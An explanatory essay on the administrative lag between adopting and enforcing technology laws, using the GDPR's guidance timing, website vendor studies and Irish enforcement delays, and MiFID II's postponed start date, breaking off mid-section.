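# How the delay between passing and enforcing a law shapes technology regulation

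## The stages between passing a law and enforcing it

A technology law seldom binds anyone on the day lawmakers pass it. Officials publish the text, the law enters into force, and its duties start to apply months or years later. Meanwhile, agencies write detailed rules and governments appoint regulators. Eventually a regulator opens an investigation, fines somebody and defends the fine in court. The administrative lag is the time from a law's adoption to its first effective penalties. Firms make many of their decisions about a new law during this lag, and those decisions partly determine what the law achieves.

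### The stages and who controls them

The table follows an EU regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Lawmakers agree the final text | European Parliament and Council (the member states' ministers) |
| Official publication | The text appears in the EU's Official Journal | EU Publications Office |
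| Entry into force | The law formally exists | Parliament and Council, in the law's last article |
| Application date | The duties begin to bind | Parliament and Council; moving the date takes a new law |
| Detailed rules and guidance | Firms learn what compliance involves in practice | European Commission, EU agencies, standards bodies |
| Appointment of authorities | Regulators receive powers and staff | National governments, sometimes the Commission |
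| First investigation | A regulator opens a case | The regulator |
| First penalty | The regulator fines a firm or orders a change | The regulator |
| Court review | Judges uphold, reduce or annul the penalty | The firm, which chooses whether to sue, and the courts |

Detailed rules and the appointment of authorities can each come well before or well after the application date.

EU law distinguishes between a regulation's entry into force and its application. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023) gives standard wording for each. A regulation normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, and a separate clause sets the date from which it applies. Between the two dates, the Commission can start using its powers under the regulation, but firms do not yet have to comply with it. Directives add another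 step, because each member state must write the provisions into national law by a deadline. National governments often set the penalties, even under a regulation.

In other countries, different bodies control the timing. In the UK, according to LexisNexis' *Entry into force meaning*, the start date is set either in the Act itself or by a commencement order, which a minister uses to bring provisions into force. In the US, Congress often passes a statute that empowers an agency to write the binding rules. Firms there may have to wait for the agency, then for the courts, and then for the next president's position on the rules.

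The administrative lag contains three intervals. The preparation window runs from a law's adoption to its application date, and the enforcement gap runs from that date to the first effective penalties. Together, these two make up the whole lag. The guidance lag, which overlaps them, is the time firms wait for the detailed rules, standards or official guidance they need to comply. If it outlasts the preparation window, the law applies before firms know in detail what it requires.

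The usual preparation period in the EU is 18 to 24 months, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allowed two years.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, illustrates the enforcement gap. The Commission placed the social network X, formerly Twitter, in the Act's strictest tier in April 2023 (Goodwin, *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*, 2025). After a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and the barriers it put in front of researchers. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X and its owner, Elon Musk, then asked the EU's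 General Court to annul it, and in September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission told reporters that it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The gap therefore lasted more than two years if the fine counts as an effective penalty, but was still open in late September 2026 if only a final judgment does.

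### Why lawmakers grant time

In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, the legal economist Shavell (2008) argues from cost that a new rule should sometimes exempt people who complied with the old one. For example, a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules at the time, and a better and cheaper scrubber has since become available. In invented numbers, the old scrubber prevents 80 of harm, while the new one prevents 150 and costs 100 to buy and fit. A new factory should have to install the new scrubber, because it would prevent 150 of harm for 100. The old factory's scrubber already removes part of the smoke, so replacing it would prevent only an extra 70 of harm for the same money, and society does better to leave it in place.

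The argument applies only to durable investments. Lawmakers can change a rule about how often a firm inspects its tanks for leaks at once, because last year's inspections don't affect the cost of this year's. But Shavell counts staff training and record-keeping systems as durable, so the argument would apply to much of a software company's compliance work.

Fairness is the older reason to soften a change in the law. People arranged their affairs under the old rule, and the US Supreme Court held in 1994 that they "should have an opportunity to know what the law is". Shavell accepts that this favours stable rules, but he rejects the claim that justified changes in the law would deter people from worthwhile activities. In a later article, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014), he gave another reason to soften the change. Firms can hardly insure against it, because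 it affects all of them at once. Nash and Masur, in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, likewise conclude that private insurers could not price the risk. Any relief must therefore come from government, and they think an independent agency is often the best body to decide on it.

Regulators also need time, and lawmakers can underestimate how much. The European Commission lists five steps in building a data system for supervisors: settle the requirements, write specifications, develop, test and deploy. The requirements are the detailed rules, so finishing those rules late delays every later step. Such systems ran so late for MiFID II, the EU's rulebook for financial markets, that lawmakers postponed its start date by a year.

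### The main transitional devices

Grandfathering lets existing products or plants stay under the old rules, temporarily or permanently. The scrubber example supports the practice. The best-known example against it is the American exemption for old coal-fired power stations, which even Shavell, who defends grandfathering, calls problematic. The exemption lasted a long time, and owners could maintain and substantially modify very dirty plants without losing it. Such an exemption gives owners a reason to keep old plants running and put off building clean ones, so pollution can end up higher than if lawmakers had done nothing.

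The tax scholar Graetz argued that phased-in or delayed effective dates are often preferable to grandfathering. Shavell replied that this holds for taxes but not for standards. A tax lets each firm decide whether an upgrade is worth the money, so lawmakers don't need to exempt firms for which it would be a waste, whereas a standard forces every firm to upgrade. Most duties in technology laws look more like standards than taxes, which strengthens the case for some relief, though not for indefinite relief.

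Some laws take effect in stages, with different parts starting on different dates. Article 113 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, is an elaborate example. The bans on certain AI practices applied from February 2025. The chapters on governance and penalties mostly followed in August 2025, a year before the Act's general application date, so that authorities would be in place when most of the duties began. When the Commission considered staging for MiFID II, it objected that firms would have to build their systems in pieces and that lawmakers would need extra transitional rules to specify which duties had begun.

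During a grace period, the legal duty already applies, but the regulator accepts late compliance or withholds penalties. The US Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a 2012 rule on coal-fired generators, required compliance by 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had built extensions to 2016 into the rule and granted them widely, according to *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022).

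Postponement is a later law or decision that moves an application date already set. The EU's drafting template for it is a single line replacing one date with another, although lawmakers must still pass it. American agencies have tried to postpone rules on their own. In 2017 the incoming Trump administration delayed a series of rules that agencies had already published, and federal courts struck down several of the delays, in some cases because the agency had skipped public consultation. Firms can plan around the other devices when lawmakers write them into the original text, but a postponement comes after some firms have already spent money on compliance, which benefits competitors that waited.

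### Comply now, wait, or ignore the rule

Suppose a firm faces a new duty. Doing the work now costs 100, and guidance will later change the task and add 10 of rework, so early compliance costs 110. Leaving the work to the last minute costs 130. By then, however, the firm will know whether the duty still exists. Call the probability that lawmakers drop it q, and assume the rework falls due before anyone knows the duty's fate. The expected cost of waiting is (1 − q) × 130, and waiting pays when

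(1 − q) × 130 < 110, which means q > 0.154.

Waiting is cheaper if the chance of repeal is even slightly above 15%, although late work costs 18% more than early work. The delay in issuing final guidance lowers this threshold because the firm may have to redo early work. If final guidance were already out, early compliance would cost 100, and waiting would be cheaper only if the chance of repeal were above 23%. If the firm expected 30 of rework, acting early would save nothing even with no chance of repeal.

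Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated q for the mercury rule by inferring generators' beliefs from their behaviour. They compared closures in US states whose own air-toxics standards faced little legal doubt with closures among generators subject only to the federal rule. They put the perceived probability of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 42.8% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015, so q rose from zero to 57% and fell back to almost zero within three years. These estimates come from a model, not from asking the owners what they believed. Still, q in 2014 was so far above 15% that quite different costs would have led to the same decision.

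A firm can also ignore the rule. Say the duty survives, the fine is 1,000, and the firm thinks there is an 8% chance of a penalty in the first few years. The expected fine is 80, while last-minute compliance costs 130. Complying would be cheaper only if the chance of a penalty were above 13%. This calculation leaves out lost customers and bad publicity. Regulators also often order a firm to comply as well as fining it, in which case ignoring the rule only delays the cost of complying.

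The three intervals therefore have different effects. A long guidance lag raises the cost of rework. A long preparation window reduces the last-minute rush but gives opponents more time to get the duty repealed. A long enforcement gap lowers the chance of a fine.

### What firms do, and how researchers can tell

Before enforcement begins, those affected by a law may comply early, wait, buy or stockpile under the old rules, redesign around the law's text, lobby for postponement, or leave the market.

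Companies comply early when lawmakers reward them for it. In 2005 the EPA announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which from 2010 would require coal plants in the eastern US to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide. Permits from before 2010 kept their full value, so a plant that cut emissions early could save its unused permits. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) finds that plants under the programme cut emissions by more than half between 2005 and 2010. Companies that comply early can also lose out, as some generators did when a court struck down a separate 2005 mercury rule in 2008, after they had already installed the equipment.

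Dorsey mainly studied how legal uncertainty led plants to delay investment. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the EPA should not have included them in the 2005 rule, so plants there were less sure they would have to comply than plants in other states. They installed fewer scrubbers and bought permits or switched to cleaner coal, both of which they could reverse. In December 2008 the court removed Minnesota from the rule but kept Florida and Texas in it, and many plants then went ahead with the scrubbers. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), puts the difference at 13% less pollution reduction and $124 million in extra compliance costs. This fits Stokey's theory in *Wait-and-see* (2016), in which firms stop investing until a policy question is settled and then catch up in a burst. However, research described in *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009) found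 that firms facing unclear climate rules do not always postpone investment.

Companies can legally design their products around the wording of a law. The EPA phased in its 2007 limit on nitrogen oxides from truck engines over three years and let manufacturers average emissions across their engines. Most of them built every engine to an intermediate level, which let them avoid the more expensive exhaust treatment until 2010. Lobbying for postponement is harder to see because much of it happens in private, but any firm with a temporary exemption has a reason to ask for a longer one.

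Legal uncertainty can help a regulator by leading polluting plants to close. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give the example of a generator with $150 million in future profits and a 50% chance that a court will uphold a rule requiring it to buy $200 million of equipment. Its expected profit is $50 million, so it stays open. If the court ruled first, it would close half the time. A generator with only $50 million in future profits expects to lose $50 million and closes at once, whereas an early ruling would let it stay open half the time. Many coal generators were in the second position. The economists estimate that settling early whether the mercury rule would stand would have raised profits by $1.39 billion and pollution costs by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion.

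Researchers detect these responses mainly by recording what firms did month by month around the announcement, the court rulings and the application date, and by looking for similar firms that the rule affected less or not at all. Dorsey notes that policy uncertainty is difficult to measure and that a national law usually exposes every firm in an industry at once, which leaves no comparison group. His three states gave him one by chance.

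The argument over truck sales shows how much trouble this causes. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, then economists at the Environmental Defense Fund, took monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks from 1991 to 2015 and removed the variation that oil prices, economic output and the calendar could explain. They found several thousand extra sales a month before the 2007 engine standards and about the same number missing afterwards. In *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (2022), a consultancy study for three environmental groups, Freeman, Robo and colleagues used a comparison group. They also found unusually high sales in 2006, but no matching slump in 2007 in their main model. Buying ahead should produce both a spike and a slump, since it only shifts purchases to an earlier date. They point out that truck sales tend to fall before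 recessions, and one was coming. Both studies found a spike in 2006, but its cause remains in dispute.

Buying ahead also depends on firms believing that the rule will take effect. When the EPA began reconsidering its 2027 truck standards, Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025) predicted that a rollback would reduce advance purchases. Lockridge's *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (2026) reported that by January 2026 some fleets were considering only a small advance purchase. So if firms do not stockpile, they may not mind the new rule, or they may not expect it to take effect.

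Ignoring anticipation also distorts estimates of a law's effect once it applies. Suppose dealers normally sell 20,000 trucks a month, but sell 24,000 just before a standard takes effect and 16,000 just after. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 8,000 a month, even if the standard has no lasting effect on sales. The comparison has to start before firms learned of the rule, but that date may be unclear for a law that was negotiated for years.

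## The GDPR: two years of notice, then few fines

The GDPR is a good case for studying how firms use a long preparation period, because lawmakers set its application date at the start and never moved it. The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016 and published it on 4 May. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, almost 25 months after adoption. Firms could have started studying it earlier, since the European Commission had proposed it in January 2012.

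The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data, including online identifiers as well as names and addresses. A common identifier is the cookie, a small file that a website or one of its partners stores in a visitor's browser to recognise them later. Organisations need a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent. They must collect no more than they need, explain what they do with it, and let people see, correct and delete it. The law also binds firms outside the EU that target people inside it. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

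Much of what the GDPR required was already in EU law. A 1995 directive protected personal data, and since 2009 the ePrivacy directive, a separate law on electronic communications, had required websites to get consent for cookies they did not strictly need. The GDPR set a stricter standard of consent, required more documentation and allowed much larger fines.

### Guidance in the last eight months

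Before the GDPR applied, national data protection regulators coordinated through a joint committee, the Article 29 Working Party. It published guidelines on the new law throughout the two-year notice period, but those that mattered most to websites and advertisers came near the end.

| Date | Guidance | Time left before 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2017 | Draft guidelines on profiling and automated decisions | 31 weeks |
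| 28 November 2017 | Draft guidelines on consent and on transparency | 25 weeks |
| 6 February 2018 | Guidelines on exceptions for sending data outside the EU; draft guidelines on accrediting certification bodies | 15 weeks |
| 11 April 2018 | Final guidelines on transparency, adopted at the same meeting as those on consent | 6 weeks |
| 25 May 2018 | A new board of regulators endorses the earlier guidelines | None |
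| November 2018 | Clarification of when a firm outside the EU "targets" people in it | Six months late |

A briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site, gives the date of the profiling draft, and Zetoony's *Article 29 Working Party Guidance* lists the November and February papers. Regulators were still taking comments on consent and transparency until 23 January, according to the European direct-marketing federation's notice, *Article 29 Working Party Published Draft Guidelines on Consent and Transparency* (FEDMA, 2018). They adopted both texts at their April meeting (Article 29 Working Party, *April 2018 Plenary Meeting*, 2018). *Transparency* (2018), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), gives 11 April as the date of the final transparency guidelines. The EDPB, which replaced the Working Party, adopted its predecessor's guidelines on the day the law began to apply (EDPB, 2018).

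A website that built its consent forms on the November draft therefore had six weeks to check them against the final version. Firms that started early risked having to redo the work, a risk that favoured waiting in the earlier worked example. IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade body, also released its standard system for recording visitors' consent and passing it to advertisers only just before the deadline.

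Website operators still knew that they should ask visitors for consent. Regulators had told them so as early as 2012, and the regulation's text had defined consent since 2016. But they lacked details, such as how to word a banner or whether continuing to browse counted as agreement.

### What firms did with the two years

About eight months before the deadline, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, published a representative survey of 507 German companies with at least 20 employees. A third had not yet dealt with the GDPR. 13% had started or completed initial measures, up from 8% a year earlier. Among companies that had looked at the law, 47% thought they had done a tenth of the work or less, and 19% expected to finish on time.

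Those companies complained most often that they could not estimate the cost (52%), that the law was uncertain (43%) and that they had no practical guidance (32%). The survey came before the draft guidance on profiling, consent and transparency, so the complaint about guidance was fair. But 42% of companies kept no records of how they processed data, down from 46% a year before, even though the existing law already required such records. Missing guidance is a poor explanation for that, and low expectations of enforcement may be a better one.

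Surveys elsewhere gave more positive results. IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, combined 12 surveys of 10,247 respondents in total, run from September 2016 to July 2018. About 6% of organisations had complied early or expected to, and another 36% reported or expected full compliance by the deadline. Some 32% planned to comply partly by the deadline and finish afterwards, 9% were unprepared, and 17% did not know.

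The higher IAPP figures partly reflect who answered. About a third of respondents worked at companies with 5,000 or more employees, and 42% were in the US or Canada, whereas Bitkom's sample represented ordinary German firms. The analysis also pools forecasts made 20 months before the deadline with answers from the final weeks before it, and only one small survey was taken afterward. The 42% who claimed full compliance were therefore mostly predicting their own compliance.

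In the five IAPP surveys that asked about budgets, 38% of respondents put their organisation's spending above $5 million and 29% put it between $1 million and $5 million. These figures have a similar weakness, since one survey from April 2018 supplied more than two-thirds of the answers, judging by sample sizes. Still, budgets of this size suggest that large companies did not ignore the law, and many spent heavily but still expected to miss the date.

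Websites allow a better test than surveys because anyone can check what the sites changed and when. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 member states, more than 6,500 sites, from January to October 2018. It also used older versions of their privacy policies from the Internet Archive. More than 60% of sites made no change to their policies in 2016 or 2017. Half updated them in May 2018, just before the deadline.

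Sites also rushed to add cookie notices. In January 2018, 46.1% of the sites displayed one, and by the end of May 62.1% did. The share with a privacy policy rose by 4.9 percentage points, to an average of 84.5%. Between June and the end of the study, the two shares rose by only about one point each. If late guidance alone had held sites back, many should have kept making changes after May as they absorbed it.

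Degeling and colleagues found much less change in what sites did with visitors' data. The amount of tracking in June was about the same as in January. Only 147 sites stopped using tracking libraries (ready-made code that follows visitors), and 37 asked for explicit consent before activating them. Most consent notices required visitors to opt out, although regulators said consent had to be an active choice. Sites did the cheap and visible part first, because a new privacy policy takes a few days of legal work, whereas removing trackers can cost a site part of its income.

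### A sudden drop in outside vendors

The most detailed study of the deadline itself covers the outside technology vendors that most websites use to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add social media sharing buttons. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts each vendor's servers and often sends an identifier. A researcher can therefore list a site's vendors by loading the page and recording the contacts.

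Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, counted the vendors used by the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world as a whole. They scanned the resulting 27,303 sites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, routing their visits through France so that the sites would treat them as EU visitors. Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors, and one site used 199.

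The economists then compared each site with itself, using the regression

yᵢₜ = μ + θᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of vendors that site i uses t weeks after the deadline, and μ is the average number before the deadline. The term θᵢ captures permanent differences between sites, λₜ is the average change by week t, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

A week after the deadline, the average number of vendors had fallen by 14.9%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of that fall came between the scan of 23–24 May and the next, which began on 25 May. After two years' notice, most sites that cut vendors did so within about two days. The table shows the changes by type of vendor, using a slightly different calculation that gives an overall fall of 14.4%.

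| Type of vendor | Average per site before the deadline | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 14.54 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% |
| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% |

Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, because the GDPR covers foreign sites that target people in the EU, and some sites applied their new settings to visitors everywhere. They also had only one scan from before the deadline. If many sites had cut vendors in April, they would have missed it and understated the law's effect. But other research they cite shows that vendor use was stable or rising before the deadline. The drop was also so abrupt, and so widespread across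 types of vendor, that a coincidence is very unlikely. The estimates for later months are weaker, because more unrelated changes could have affected them.

Johnson and colleagues' results differ from those of Degeling and colleagues, who saw no significant change in tracking. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Degeling and colleagues compared January with June, while the largest drop came one week after the deadline and then began to reverse. The two teams also counted different things. Degeling and colleagues searched for known advertising and tracking code, whereas Johnson and colleagues counted every vendor they could identify.

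The size of the cut depended on how much a site stood to lose. Sites with advertisements and large audiences, which used the most vendors, cut the most. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as much as sites whose visitors were mostly in the EU. The economists suggest that this is because regulators calculate the maximum fine from worldwide revenue. A site that earns 5% of its revenue from EU visitors risks the same percentage fine as one that earns all of it there, but gains far less from taking the risk. If they are right, firms were responding to the possible fine about two and a half years before any regulator had imposed one in this industry.

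### Fewer vendors, larger shares for the biggest

Websites cut some vendors more than others. The economists measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every vendor's market share. A market with four equal vendors scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. They defined a vendor's share by the number of websites using it, because they had no data on prices or revenue.

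The concentration index for all vendors rose 17% in the week after the deadline, from 146 to 171. Both numbers are low because the calculation combines advertising networks, video hosts and chat widgets into one market. In advertising alone, the index rose 25%, from 348 to 436, still far below the 2,500 points above which American regulators then called a market highly concentrated.

Cases where a site used two competing vendors before the deadline and dropped one afterwards are easier to interpret. When one of the two was Google's advertising platform, sites kept Google 98.9% of the time. When the two were social media vendors and one was Facebook, sites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen by 6.2%.

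Google and Facebook lost customers, but their rivals lost more. The share of sites using Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and Facebook's share of sites fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Johnson and colleagues found little evidence for some economists' prediction that consent rules would favour famous companies because visitors are more likely to agree to names they recognise. Concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site used a tool for asking consent, so the websites themselves seem to have chosen the larger vendors. Perhaps these vendors offered better services, or websites thought that a large vendor would comply with the law or draw regulators' attention away from them.

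Peukert and colleagues (2022) also found that the GDPR increased concentration among web technology vendors, with Google playing the dominant part. According to Johnson and colleagues, the study used public records of pages loaded from the US, where the law does not protect visitors, and so measured how far sites changed their behaviour for everyone. The finding is more convincing because two studies reached it with different data, although both rely on comparisons of before and after.

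Investors may have reacted as well. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture capital investment in EU technology firms was lower around the GDPR's start, and that the size of the effect was linked to how strict businesses considered the local regulator to be. When enforcement turns out to be weak, a website can quickly restore a vendor it removed, but a start-up that never received funding does not come back. Smaller vendors that lost essential customers in May 2018 may also have closed for good, though Johnson and colleagues found that vendors leaving the market played little part in the changes they observed.

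### Why the numbers recovered

By the end of 2018, the average site had as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. Only advertising remained clearly different, with 6% fewer vendors per site and a concentration index 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues estimated how much of the recovery each possible cause could explain.

Consent tools account for about 1.4% of the recovery in vendor use. A site that had stopped using vendors on 25 May might have installed a banner, collected visitors' consent and switched the vendors back on. The share of sites with such a tool rose by 4.9 percentage points between the first week after the deadline and December, and sites that adopted one used about 0.55 more vendors. Multiplying the two gives about 0.03 vendors per site, against a recovery of 1.95. Vendors that withdrew from Europe and later returned account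 for another 2%.

Ordinary growth explains more of the recovery. According to Peukert and colleagues, vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. Six months at that rate would add about 0.44 vendors to an average of 14.54, or a little over a fifth of the recovery. Without the GDPR, the average might have reached 15 vendors by December, so a return to 14.6 would mean that the law was still holding the number down by nearly 3%.

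About three quarters of the recovery therefore has no measured cause. Weak enforcement is the most obvious possible explanation. Regulators fined no websites over their vendors in 2018, and sites may have concluded that the risk was smaller than they had feared. Johnson and colleagues call this speculation, because they could not observe what sites expected. They used two proxies, which they consider flawed: how often people searched the web for the GDPR, and how strict companies in each country had considered their regulator in a 2008 survey. Sites used fewer vendors when public interest was high, and interest fell sharply after May. Sites under strict regulators added back fewer vendors than others, as the explanation would predict, but they had also cut fewer initially.

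They also found that only a third of the website–vendor links that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year. Most of the growth came from sites connecting to vendors they had not used before May. If sites had simply decided that the law would not be enforced, more of them would probably have reconnected their old vendors. Some probably used the deadline to clear out old code and then went on adding new services as usual. The new connections could still reflect weak enforcement, since a site that feared a fine would also hesitate to add a new vendor, but they could reflect ordinary business growth too.

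Later events best support the enforcement explanation. In autumn 2020 IAB Europe introduced a revised version of its consent system. In spring 2021 sites faced an enforcement deadline set by the CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which had by then imposed its first large fines over cookies. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use fell and concentration rose around both dates, as they had in May 2018. Websites evidently could still cut vendors when they expected consequences.

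### Why penalties took years

The GDPR leaves enforcement to national regulators but assigns cross-border cases to a lead authority, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU base. A person can still complain to the regulator in their own country, which passes any cross-border case to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. Lawyers call this system the one-stop shop because a company deals mainly with one regulator instead of 27 or more.

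Google, Facebook's owner Meta, TikTok and X all have their main EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on most of the largest cases, which creates a queue. In a 2020 EDPB survey, 21 of 30 national authorities across Europe reported too little staff, money or technical equipment. A year after the GDPR began to apply, the European Commission acknowledged that regulators needed to enforce it more vigorously.

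For cookies, the enforcement gap lasted two and a half years. In December 2020 the CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues count these as the first GDPR penalties on sites for their cookie practices, but the CNIL relied on the French version of the ePrivacy directive. The lead-authority system does not cover that directive, so the CNIL could act against Google without waiting for Ireland. It then fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000 in July 2021, and Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. The administrative lag for cookies, counted from the GDPR's adoption, was more than four and a half years.

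Large Irish cases have taken longer still. On 21 September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million for unlawfully using people's location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). The first complaints came in 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026), and Google had changed several practices by the time of the decision. In November 2026 the DPC fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million after an inquiry it had opened in January 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

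Even then, a fine becomes payable under Irish law only when a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect while an appeal is under way (Data Protection Commission). By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines since the GDPR began to apply and had collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). By the start of 2026, companies had paid €17 million of the roughly €1 billion in fines it imposed in 2022 (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026). The DPC explained that most of the cases were under appeal.

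Delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money and the fine does not accrue interest, paying a fine of 100 eight years after the offence is equivalent to paying about 54 at the time of the offence, before counting any chance that a court reduces it. A decision can matter long before the fine is paid, because it may order the company to change its product and it shows other companies how the regulator interprets the law. But a company deciding in 2018 how carefully to comply had to weigh a large fine some years away against revenue it could earn immediately.

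Some complaints from ordinary people have also remained open for years. In 2026 the Irish website TheStory.ie published figures that the DPC had released under freedom of information law. According to these figures, 111 complaints received between May 2018 and the end of 2020 were still open, along with 102 from 2021, 155 from 2022 and 248 from 2023.

The DPC replied that only about 2.5% of complaints from before 2024 were still open, and that most of these were waiting for an inquiry, a court case or the resolution of some complex issue. The yearly figures support this, with 616 complaints open out of roughly 23,200. Most people who complained therefore got an outcome, though often slowly. But the open complaints matter more than their number suggests, because a complaint that has to wait for an inquiry or a lawsuit is more likely to concern a practice that affects many people.

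The DPC's workload is growing faster than its output. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, including requests for advice as well as complaints, and concluded 11,734 (Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*). New cases rose 45% from 2024, while concluded cases rose 12%. The DPC also concluded 208 complaints about cross-border matters, up from 145, and issued final decisions in four large inquiries. The commissioners noted that many complainants now use AI tools, which adds to the volume and complexity of the documents they send. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of the year and a budget of €29 million. Its fines go to the Irish treasury and don't add to its budget.

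Those figures support two opposite views of the DPC. Critics can point out that a single €530 million fine, on TikTok for sending users' data to China, made up nearly all of the €530.8 million the DPC imposed in 2025. Defenders can answer that few regulators have issued €4 billion in fines with so few staff. Johnson and colleagues, who looked at the early record, also observed that large technology companies had not escaped penalties by basing themselves in Ireland. It is harder to dispute that websites and platforms operated for years after May 2018 without knowing what a regulator would punish.

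### Deadlines for regulators from 2027

In July 2023 the Commission proposed a law to speed up cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2025, and the law appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation 2025/2518 on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027 (eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*), so regulators also got time to prepare, about 15 months.

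The main change is a time limit on the lead authority. Under the final text, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025), it must send its draft decision to the other regulators within 15 months of confirming that it is responsible for the case. It can extend the limit once, by up to 12 months, in complex cases. A simpler procedure sets the limit at 12 months when the legal questions are straightforward, for example because regulators have already decided similar cases. The lead authority must also summarise the key issues for the other regulators within the first three months, so that they can object to the scope of an investigation before it is nearly finished.

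The time limits are fairly soft. A regulator that misses one can still issue a valid decision, so a company can't escape a fine because the regulator was slow. But a court must take the missed limit into account when someone sues a regulator for failing to handle a complaint. Once an extended limit has passed, another regulator that has warned of an urgent need to protect people can also impose temporary measures in its own country. That may be the stronger incentive to act on time, since the lead authority would lose some control of the case.

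The deadlines also cover only the period up to the draft decision. The regulation sets some shorter limits for the later negotiation between regulators, but these do not cover all of it. The deadlines do not apply to national courts and would not make an Irish fine payable sooner. They apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after the start date, so the old cases in Dublin will continue under the old rules.

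If somebody complained about a large platform in the first week of April 2027, the lead authority would have to accept the case by about mid-May and send out its draft by August 2028. If it used the full extension, the draft would be due by August 2029, more than eleven years after the GDPR began to apply.

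## MiFID II: a start date moved because regulators' systems were late

Lawmakers kept to the GDPR's start date although firms and regulators were both behind, but they delayed MiFID II's by a year because regulators could not finish a database in time.

The EU adopted the MiFID II package, a directive and a regulation, on 15 May 2014. It replaced rules that had applied since November 2007 and had let new trading venues compete with the established stock exchanges. Trading in a single share had since spread across many venues, some of which hid offers to buy or sell from outsiders until a trade had happened, a practice known as dark trading.

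MiFID II extended the duty to publish prices before and after trades from shares to bonds and derivatives, and it capped dark trading. Firms that trade by algorithm faced new rules, including minimum price steps and obligations on those that continuously offer to buy and sell. Fund managers had to pay separately for investment research, which brokers had usually supplied in return for trading commissions.

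### The missing database

Lawmakers knew the package was complex, so they allowed about 30 months before it was due to apply on 3 January 2017. On 2 October 2015 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, told the European Commission that a delay was unavoidable.

The obstacle was FIRDS, a register in which ESMA and the national regulators had to describe every financial instrument covered by the law in a uniform way. They had to connect it to about 300 trading venues and collect data on about 15 million instruments, according to the Commission's announcement, which EUbusiness published. They were building most of the software from scratch.

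Much of the package could not work without this data. For example, a venue can delay publishing some trades in hard-to-sell bonds, but regulators can only decide which bonds qualify once they know how much each one trades across all venues. Investment firms needed the register to know which trades to report. Regulators also needed reports of holdings in commodity derivatives to enforce the new limits on those holdings.

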